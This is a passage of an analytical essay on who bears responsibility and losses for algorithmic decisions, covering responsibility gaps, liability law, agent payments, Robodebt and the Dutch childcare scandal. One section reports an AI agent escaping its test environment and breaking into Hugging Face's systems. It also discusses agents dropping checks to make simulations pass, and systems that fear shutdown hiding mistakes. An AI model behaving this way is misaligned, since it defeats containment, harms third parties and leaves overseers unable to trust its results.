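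In the last case there may be nobody to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think this is nothing new. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that as long as the risk was as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. They point out that courts hearing medical negligence cases have become less willing to let doctors decide what counts as good enough practice. Even if a software company sincerely believes that nobody could get below 350 wrongful refusals, a judge might disagree.

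The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that the gap exists. He argues that either someone is to blame or the demand for someone to blame is a mistake. A claimant may find this unsatisfying, because when no one is to blame, her anger has no proper target. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older one, which software is unlikely to resolve, about how much weight such feelings should have in a theory of responsibility.

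### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that we should sometimes leave them open, particularly for tragic choices, where two duties conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients will fail one of them whatever she does. She may feel guilty for years, and other people may blame her for not choosing as they would have. She could hand the decision to a colleague, but then the colleague would carry the burden. A machine, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't suffer from having made such a choice. Delegating to it could therefore spare the doctor, but not if everyone still traces the blame back to her.

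Danaher therefore rejects Di Nucci's view that delegation leaves responsibility unchanged. People who take a dispute to an arbitrator can be right to do so even if the ruling turns out badly, and the point of having an arbitrator is to separate the decision to use one from the ruling itself. He attaches conditions, though. The choice has to be a tragic one, the system has to be reliable, and people should discuss the delegation openly beforehand.

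The obvious danger is "agency laundering", in which someone uses a machine to hide their own part in a harm. Danaher takes the term from Alan Rubel and his colleagues, whose example is Facebook. Its automated system was found to have offered advertisers antisemitic target groups. The company promised changes but pointed to the system's complexity and denied responsibility, although it controlled the system and earned money from the advertisements.

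Danaher's argument gives the benefits office little support. Misreading a payslip isn't a tragic choice, because the claimant qualified and should have been paid. Choosing how many wrongful refusals to accept for each wrong payment is closer to a tragic choice, but the office profits from choosing badly, which makes laundering more likely. The argument would suit an office that had to divide fifty emergency flats among two hundred homeless families.

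### Several gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one gap, in culpability, and that there are at least three more. The table applies their four gaps to the office.

| Gap | How it could look at the office | What might narrow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a fair excuse for the misread payslip | Giving someone the knowledge and power to prevent such errors |
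| Moral accountability | Anna can't explain the refusal to the claimant, or to herself | Reasons she can understand, and time to discuss them |
| Public accountability | The office can't explain its refusals to a court or parliament | Contracts that oblige the company to disclose how the system works |
| Active responsibility | The developers think that preventing harm to claimants is someone else's job | Training, clear duties and managers who take both seriously |

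Some of these gaps existed before machine learning. Large bureaucracies have always made it hard to find the person at fault, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Software of any kind can make this worse by moving discretion from caseworkers to programmers. If the law uses the term "household income" and a programmer has to decide whether a student's holiday wages count, her decision applies to every claimant, and few people outside the company will know she made it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors could not or would not explain the failures of welfare systems they ran for American states.

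More explainable software would help with some of this, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating it as a complete solution. Specialists may be able to reconstruct a decision weeks later even though nobody could have predicted it in time to stop it. Compensation isn't enough either, since it can leave the people who build and use a system with little reason to prevent the next error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so that for each relevant action at least one person understands what the system can and can't do and knows that others may rightly hold them to account for that action.

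An office could comply with that on paper by naming Anna. She would then answer for refusals she has neither the time nor the information to check.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. The title compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human protects the technology's reputation.

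One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without their readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control without the protections that normally stop them from making a dangerous movement. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to keep it flying. The crew had enough height to recover by pushing the nose down.

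The cockpit's design made this harder to see. The control sticks didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

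The French investigators listed several causes, including the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and reactions. According to Elish, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. One report waited until its second half to mention that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. The autopilot is considered to have worked properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover looks like the pilot's failure.

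Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake. She objects that people judged it without considering how the system had made it more likely, since pilots who mostly monitor a computer lose practice at flying by hand. Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), which summarises separate research on the crash, also attributes the escalation to the interaction between the pilots and the technology. The evidence about blame is weaker, because it rests largely on a selection of press coverage, and the official inquiry was fairer than the headlines.

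Elish also gives a counterexample. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. A benefits scandal tends to come out slowly too, so the newspapers may well blame the software or the minister. Anna is more likely to be blamed when a single claimant complains and the office looks up who signed the letter.

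### Luhmann on responsibility and accountability

Luhmann distinguished responsibility from accountability, though most people would call both responsibility. Organisations rarely have all the information that a decision requires, so someone has to draw a conclusion from what is available and pass it on to colleagues, who use it without going back to the evidence. In Luhmann's terms, the person who drew the conclusion has absorbed uncertainty and so taken responsibility. Accountability means having to answer for the conclusion afterwards if it was wrong. When a caseworker looks at three smudged payslips and enters an income of 1,240 euros, he takes responsibility, and the payments clerk can transfer the money without opening the file. If the figure is wrong, his supervisor will hold him accountable.

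*Algorithmic responsibility without accountability* (Besio, Fedtke and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to software. An algorithm that turns smudged payslips into an income figure absorbs uncertainty just as the caseworker did, so it can take responsibility in Luhmann's sense, but nobody can make it answer for an error. Responsibility is spread across people and technology, and accountability becomes disputed. Besio and colleagues expect this to affect trust within organisations and their capacity for innovation. A caseworker who may have to answer for conclusions she didn't draw has good reason to copy her supervisor on emails and avoid trying anything new.

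The analysis explains why it can be so hard to say who was in charge of a decision. The part of the work that a person used to be accountable for is no longer done by someone who can be asked about it. This doesn't make the algorithm morally responsible, and an office that quoted the analysis in a refusal letter would be misusing it.

In practice, people usually find someone to hold responsible for an algorithm's decision. Grothe-Hammer, in *Die De-Organisation von Organisation?*, follows Luhmann in treating a decision as a kind of communication, one that people understand as a choice between alternatives. An algorithm never chooses in this sense, because it turns an input into a fixed or random output. But a claimant who gets a letter with the result reads it as a decision that could have gone the other way, so she looks for whoever made it. Grothe-Hammer observes that people usually hold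 the organisation responsible, even though its members took less part in the decision than they used to. In 2015, for example, a racist search term led users of Google Maps to the White House. The software had learned the connection from what outsiders wrote, but Google apologised and switched off some of the map's functions.

Grothe-Hammer describes where people place responsibility, which may not be where it belongs. He notes that organisations sometimes hold people responsible for decisions they had almost nothing to do with, which is also Elish's worry. In Google's case the result seems fair, since the company designed the software and chose where to use it. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, Beckers and Teubner suggest treating people and algorithms as a single collective actor when they are too entangled for anyone to separate their contributions. That could help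 a claimant who can't prove who did what, though it might also spare the manager some scrutiny.

### Delegates with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that delegating to people is reasonable partly because they have something to lose. A caseworker who enters the wrong income, for example, has a job and a reputation to protect. Institutions don't have to count on everyone being good, because they can investigate misconduct and limit a person's future, and that prospect affects how people act beforehand. An AI system has no such future to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but they are then adjusting a tool, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

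His main example is an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a check, which would hide evidence that something was physically wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would have to fear being found out. Being able to predict the damage doesn't give the agent the same reason to hold back. If its task rewards finishing the run, better prediction might even help it find a neater shortcut.

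DeBardeleben also discusses a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent escaped its test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills. The agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking roughly 17,600 actions over several days. He objects to saying that the model "went rogue". In his view, it kept pursuing its assigned task after the containment failed, and people had set that task, relaxed the model's refusals and built the containment.

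Fear of consequences is only one reason people behave well, however. In the experiments by Köbis and his colleagues, many human agents gave up money rather than cheat for someone else, so conscience can restrain people without any threat. An explicit ban also reduced cheating by machines, even though they have nothing to lose. DeBardeleben would accept both points, since he calls training models to behave well essential. He denies only that such training can replace accountability.

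He considers the objection that penalties might deter future systems if they came to care about consequences, for example by wanting to keep running or to keep a good reputation. He replies that most current systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that creating such preferences could be dangerous, because a system that feared being shut down might hide its mistakes or resist. This is a good reason not to build such systems on purpose, but people who fear penalties may hide their mistakes too. The threat of losing his job over an error makes a caseworker careful, but it also gives him a reason to hide any error he makes.

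The other objection is that holding firms liable may be enough. Nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to answer for itself, and the law deals with the companies that make and use them. DeBardeleben agrees with much of this and doesn't want to move blame from the deployer to the machine. But liability affects the machine only through the organisation, and often after the harm has happened. Something such as narrow permissions, or an independent review before a change takes effect, still has to stop the agent from dropping the check.

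Where victims notice the harm and can prove it, firms probably do install such safeguards because they expect to pay damages if they don't. At the benefits office, a wrongly refused claimant may never learn that the algorithm misread her payslip, and the office keeps her 3,000 euros unless she complains. Even if she complains and wins, the money may arrive after she has lost her flat. A second person who compares the figure with the payslip before the letter goes out would help her more than a manager who answers for the mistake later.

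## Arranging who pays for a wrong decision

A claimant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses loses 3,000 euros, whoever is to blame, and she bears that loss unless a rule, a contract or an insurer shifts it to somebody else. Lawmakers sometimes shift losses deliberately. In the United States, Regulation E makes banks refund many fraudulent electronic payments, and Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* describes it as an "intentionally bank-funded anti-fraud regime". The benefits office already has one such rule, under which it pays claimants who appeal and win.

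### What appeals leave behind

Suppose a fifth of the 350 people whom the algorithm wrongly refuses each year appeal and win. The office pays those 70 people the 210,000 euros it owed them. The other 280 lose a total of 840,000 euros, perhaps because they never suspected a mistake or couldn't face the paperwork.

Rechecking all 2,000 refusals would cost 80,000 euros. If the caseworkers found every mistake, the office would have to pay all 350 claims, which would cost it 840,000 euros more than waiting for appeals and leave it 920,000 euros worse off in total. A manager who looks only at her budget therefore has little reason to order the recheck unless the office has to bear the claimants' losses.

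Repayment alone doesn't do that. Even if all 350 people appealed and won, the office would pay only what it would have paid by deciding correctly, and it would have saved the cost of the recheck. It has to lose something extra for each mistake. Let *a* be the share of wrong refusals that end in a successful appeal, and *s* the extra sum the office pays each time, such as compensation for an eviction. Ignoring the cost of handling appeals, a perfect recheck is cheaper for the office if

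350 × *a* × (3,000 + *s*) > 350 × 3,000 + 80,000

If everyone appealed, an extra 229 euros per case would be enough. If only a fifth do, the extra sum must exceed about 13,100 euros, because the payment in each successful appeal also has to cover four people who never appealed. A court is unlikely to award that much over a 3,000-euro claim. It would probably be easier to have an outside auditor estimate the number of wrong refusals from a sample and charge the office for all of them. But a public office pays with public money, so the charges may not change what the manager does unless they come out of her own budget.

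### Carelessness, danger and defects

Under fault liability, the claimant must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. The rule rewards care by sparing careful people from liability. But proving carelessness in software may require an expert who charges more than 3,000 euros, and sometimes nobody was careless, so the claimant recovers nothing.

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, discuss the case of Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon who put money into a fund run by a computer called K1. K1 was supposed to estimate investors' mood from online sources and predict the American stock market. It lost him more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Li sued the investment broker for $23 million, in the first known court claim over investment losses caused by an autonomous algorithm. Beckers and Teubner argue that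 under current law he gets nothing if the people involved did their duty, because nobody is liable for "mere machine failure".

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. A company that blasts rock pays for the windows it breaks, however careful it was, so it has to count the damage as a cost of doing business. Strict liability works less well for decisions. Every refusal costs a claimant money, including the 1,650 correct ones, so an office that had to pay for every loss its algorithm caused would pay people who don't qualify. Beckers and Teubner raise the same objection about K1, where the broker would have to pay for lawful trades that went badly. They also think it unfair to charge the operator for risks that programmers or manufacturers created.

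A legislature could limit strict liability to wrong decisions. That would be fairly easy for benefits, because the law defines who qualifies, but much harder for investments, where a sensible decision can lose money.

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. This puts the loss on the company that can correct the product. But the victim has to show a defect, and it is unclear whether an algorithm that gets 4 percent of claims wrong is defective. The software company could argue that it isn't, because the caseworkers get 6 percent wrong.

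### Matching liability to the kind of delegation

The legal scholars Beckers and Teubner oppose applying any one of these rules to every algorithm. They also reject separate rules for each industry, because legislators would focus on whatever was politically "hot" and might protect road users while leaving hospital patients exposed. They start instead from a typology by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, in which machines act individually, with people, or collectively with other machines.

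They add social theory because they don't think an algorithm's technical properties determine whether it is a tool or an agent. That depends on the role people give it and the expectations that form around that role. They distinguish three arrangements of roles and expectations, each with its own kind of risk.

| Arrangement | What happens | Example | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital assistance | Someone hands a task to an algorithm that makes its own decisions | K1 trades for an investor | The user who delegated the task |
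| Digital hybridity | People and algorithms work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions | Journalists and software search leaked documents | Usually the producer first, then the others by share |
| Digital interconnectivity | Many algorithms react to one another without human involvement | Trading algorithms crash a market | A fund that the industry finances |

The rule for digital assistance extends the old rule that an employer pays for the mistakes employees make at work. It applies if the algorithm had to decide autonomously, acted wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain, breached a duty of care and caused the damage. The user alone then pays for financial losses as well as injuries and damaged property. Under this rule, a broker who had agreed to manage Li's portfolio and delegated the work to K1 would be liable for K1's breaches of that agreement.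 Courts would first have to give the algorithm a limited legal capacity to fulfil or breach its principal's duties.

The example of hybridity is partly invented and draws on the journalists who investigated the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. Suppose their software sorts the documents as its programmers intended and the journalists check the results diligently, but together they accuse an innocent person of tax evasion, even though no single act was wrongful. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the accusation to the whole association of people and software. The victim could sue its central member, normally the software's producer but in journalism perhaps the news organisation. Whoever paid could then recover money from the other members, according to how much each controlled the association and gained from it.

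In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. The authorities pursued one trader, whose false orders had helped set it off, but much of the damage seems to have come from similarly programmed algorithms that reinforced one another faster than any person could intervene. Beckers and Teubner use Luhmann's phrase "invisible machines" for such systems, which affect people who have no contact with them. They propose a fund under the financial regulator, which users and producers of trading algorithms would pay into according to their market share. The fund would compensate victims only if the algorithms had broken a legal rule, because investors should bear ordinary market losses themselves. The regulator could also order firms to slow their algorithms down.

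A compensation fund can pay victims who would never find the right defendant. But if firms contribute according to market share, a careful firm pays as much as a careless one of the same size, unless the regulator adjusts the fee.

A misread payslip at the benefits office looks like a case of digital assistance. The office chose to delegate to save 35 euros a claim, so it seems fair that the office pays and the claimant doesn't need to find out which engineer or clerk went wrong. But if the software company knew that faint scans cause misreadings, a programmer could have foreseen the error, and the claimant might have to bring an ordinary fault claim instead. Before she sues, she can't easily find out what the company knew.

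An office could also exploit the distinction between assistance and hybridity. If it kept such poor records that nobody could tell whether Anna or the algorithm had made a decision, the claimant might have to pursue the software company first. Beckers and Teubner could reply that the office would still owe its share. They developed the scheme for private parties, and accept that the rules on state liability would need adapting before it could cover public bodies.

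Their proposal addresses a widely felt need. Most legal scholars doubt that existing law can deal with harm caused by algorithms, according to García-Micó, who reviewed the book that first set out the proposal.

### What European law covers

The European Union has instead extended product liability. Beckers and Teubner think this is inadequate because it treats the algorithm as a faulty object and ignores that the algorithm makes decisions. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that "product" now includes AI systems and other software, even software that customers only use online. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable even if it was not at fault.

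The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts must be able to order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates while they still control the software. The directive also removes the rule that made victims bear the first 500 euros of property damage.

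None of this gets the claimant her 3,000 euros. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive covers injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of non-professional data, but not lost money. A patient injured by medical software can claim under it. The claimant could perhaps claim too if the refusal made her ill, but she would have to show that she has a medically recognised condition and that a defect caused it. Otherwise she has to rely on national law, under which the directive still allows claims based on contract or fault.

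Even an injured person may lose, because manufacturers have a "development risk" defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of learning systems will presumably use this defence often, since it resembles Matthias's argument that it isn't fair to blame makers for what they couldn't foresee. Finland doesn't allow the defence, while Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products.

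Many countries were late in writing the directive into national law. By late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith, and twelve others had drafts. Januschewsky reports that Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. Private parties normally can't sue each other under a directive until it becomes national law, so some victims may have to wait.

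A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the claimant because it would have made fault claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The directive could also have helped with financial losses where national law allows such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

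Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want liability rules back. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but breaches of the Act can lead to fines without giving victims a right to damages. The charger comparison is also imperfect, because the new product rules already cover software that injures people but not software that harms them only financially.

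### What courts have decided

Courts have sometimes moved the loss without a special law on AI. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline gave no such discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

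The tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. He won under ordinary fault liability because the chatbot's statement was plainly wrong and he had kept a screenshot. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and most people would not go to a tribunal for that amount.

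A similar mistake can still cost the customer money. According to Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?*, Expedia's chatbot told Jason Wagner he could cancel a $3,519 holiday within 24 hours for a full refund, but he got only half the money back.

In 2022, Michigan's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people wrongly accused of fraud through MiDAS, the state's unemployment system, could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. MiDAS began operating in 2013, so some people had waited almost a decade, which was too long for anyone who needed the money for rent.

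In a later American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the developer of software that screened applications for employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made it their agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join his claim of age discrimination. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated. But the first shows that a court can allow a claim against a developer by treating the company as the employers' delegate, without giving the algorithm any legal capacity.

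### What contracts and insurers can shift

The office and the software company can divide losses between themselves by contract. It would make more sense for the company to pay a penalty for each wrong refusal found in an independent sample than to reimburse the office for every successful appeal. With reimbursement, the company in the example would pay 210,000 euros, and the other 280 people would still get nothing. The office would be better off than before, because the company would be paying benefits that the office had owed all along.

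Contracts can also limit what a company owes. Under the new directive, a manufacturer cannot use such a limit against a person its product injures, but that protection again excludes lost money. The claimant has no contract with the company in any case.

Insurance works best for losses that may never happen. The office can expect about 350 wrong refusals a year, so an insurer who covered them would charge their expected cost plus a margin. Insurance would be more useful against a bad update that made the algorithm misread every payslip for a month. An insurer with money at stake also has a reason to inspect the system, although the office may become less careful once someone else is paying. Liability insurance pays only what the office legally owes, so it doesn't help a claimant who has no legal claim.

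For years, many general insurance policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, but that has begun to change. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover directors and professional services. Verisk's exclusion would probably apply to an agent that writes to claimants, but it might not apply to a system that only scores claims.

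Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for companies facing claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. If the benefits algorithm continues to wrongly refuse 350 people a year, such a policy might not cover any of those errors, because that error rate was expected.

The new product liability directive may create further gaps in companies' insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product, cyber and technology policies cover the directive's wider range of harms, such as lost data and psychological injury.

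### When an agent buys the wrong thing

When a shopping agent makes a wrong purchase, the person who delegated to it usually loses the money. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she set. She may have approved the agent's access to her account weeks earlier, and the shop can see only that the access still works.

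American law treats a customer whose agent makes a wrong purchase differently depending on how she paid. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) asks whether a debit card counts as stolen if an agent uses it to buy 260 chicken nuggets. It probably doesn't if the customer gave the agent her card details. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation E, which protects customers from thieves when they use debit cards and other electronic transfers, presumes that she authorised the payment, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. She generally bears the loss unless she had told the bank that the agent no longer had her permission.

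She has more recourse if the agent paid by credit card. An agent that exceeds its instructions may still have apparent authority, meaning that others could reasonably believe she had authorised it. But she can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If she succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, although it may have had no way of knowing about her instruction. Large shops can pass that risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. Some customers will also use disputes to get out of purchases they merely regret.

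Banks have started to block outside AI agents. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts, as Faridi (2026) reports in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*. According to ActuIA, the bank also warned that customers who give agents their login details will bear any losses. Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley are also blocking agents, according to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026).

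The user may have a claim against the agent's provider, but American statutes don't settle when she does. Courts would have to consider what she told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight which meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The user can argue that she obviously wanted a connection she could catch, while the provider can argue that she never said so.

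Even if she is right, the provider's terms may limit what she gets. OpenAI's late 2024 terms for users outside Europe capped the company's liability at the greater of 100 dollars or what the user had paid for the service in the past year. Someone paying 20 dollars a month could recover at most 240 dollars for a ruined trip, unless local law overrode the cap.

Card companies have begun to write their own rules. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. Compliance should protect a provider from Visa's fines, but customers can still sue the provider. US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would generally require agents acting for users to keep a real-time record of what they do. The bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to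 the shop and the payment service, so the dispute over the shirt could still happen.

American Express has gone furthest by promising to bear some of the loss. Its planned Agent Purchase Protection, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, would cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with the company. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, customers must first try to return the goods, and the company may reject a claim if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" hotel. This second condition is understandable because nobody can check whether a hotel was the best, but people use agents partly to avoid spelling out what they want.

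The protection also requires the agent to have sent American Express a purchase request that the customer approved. The user who wanted the agent to find a shirt but not buy it never approved a purchase, so the protection might not cover her. If it didn't, she would have to dispute the charge in the ordinary way.

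## Giving affected people the means to contest, refuse and distrust

American Express can promise to bear some of its customers' losses because those customers could switch to another company, but people who depend on a benefits agency have no such leverage. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, public bodies spent years demanding money from people because of computer output that was wrong, or that was much weaker evidence than officials assumed.

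### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used automated income checks to make people pay back welfare benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the software compared the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings that recipients had declared each fortnight. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had named, often a whole year, and treated the result as the recipient's income for each fortnight.

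Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her average over the year is 500 dollars a fortnight. If each dollar above 300 reduces the benefit by 50 cents (these figures are invented), the software calculates an overpayment of 100 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. She gets a bill for 1,300 dollars, perhaps with a 10 percent penalty. She owes none of it, because Australian law based the benefit on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

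The department had compared these records for years. Its staff used to pick out the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies, contact the recipients and, if necessary, ask employers for details. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government expected the package that contained it to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so recipients now had to disprove the employer's figure themselves. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

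The software itself sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. But fixing these faults would not have made the scheme lawful, because the averaging worked as its designers intended. The institution failed when officials chose a calculation that couldn't show what anyone had earned in a given fortnight and treated the result as proof.

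Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. In December 2016 the country's main body for community welfare services wrote to the minister about wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers used his report to answer their critics. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible. Neither department acted on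 the advice or had it finalised.

In 2019 two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General then advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case and, that November, stopped raising debts from averaging alone.

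The government refunded 746 million dollars to some 381,000 people, cancelled debts of 1.751 billion, and settled a class action for 112 million in 2020. The Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of 548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share 475 million of it, an average of 3,800 dollars each. The payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, so someone who received a false bill in 2016 will have waited ten years. The scheme was meant to save taxpayers money, but they bear its total cost to the government, which SBS News puts at more than 2.4 billion dollars.

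Few officials have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one had misled the Ombudsman and the other had misled colleagues during work on the cabinet submission.

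### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials checked those with the highest scores. What a parent owed depended on how officials applied the law, not on the score. From 2012, they regarded parents as fraudsters for filling in a document incorrectly or paying too little of their share of the costs (NL Times, 2020). Dual nationality was also a ground for suspicion. Under the strict approach to recovery, a parent who had received 10,000 euros and paid 200 euros too little of her share could have to return all 10,000.

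Parents had to prove that their paperwork was in order, often without knowing what was supposed to be wrong with it, because the authority stopped payments without giving reasons. Digitisation and budget cuts had also left less help for people who struggled with forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused, because officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents based on their own suspicions about the parents' childminding agency. Even an unbiased model would have exposed some parents to a rule that could turn a 200-euro mistake into a 10,000-euro debt. But officials used the model to help choose whom to examine, so its bias affected who was likely to suffer under the rule.

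Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose penalties grew from 30,000 to 170,000 euros as they fell behind with repayments, and whose two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, though this figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

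The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the tax authority had treated more than 200 families at one agency unfairly and should compensate them. A lawyer inside the authority gave similar advice that year. Even so, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing recoveries until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020). The report found breaches of basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

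The state promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim, so taxpayers paid here too. In 2024, a second inquiry also blamed parliament and the courts. Its members wrote that the people in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", as quoted in DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

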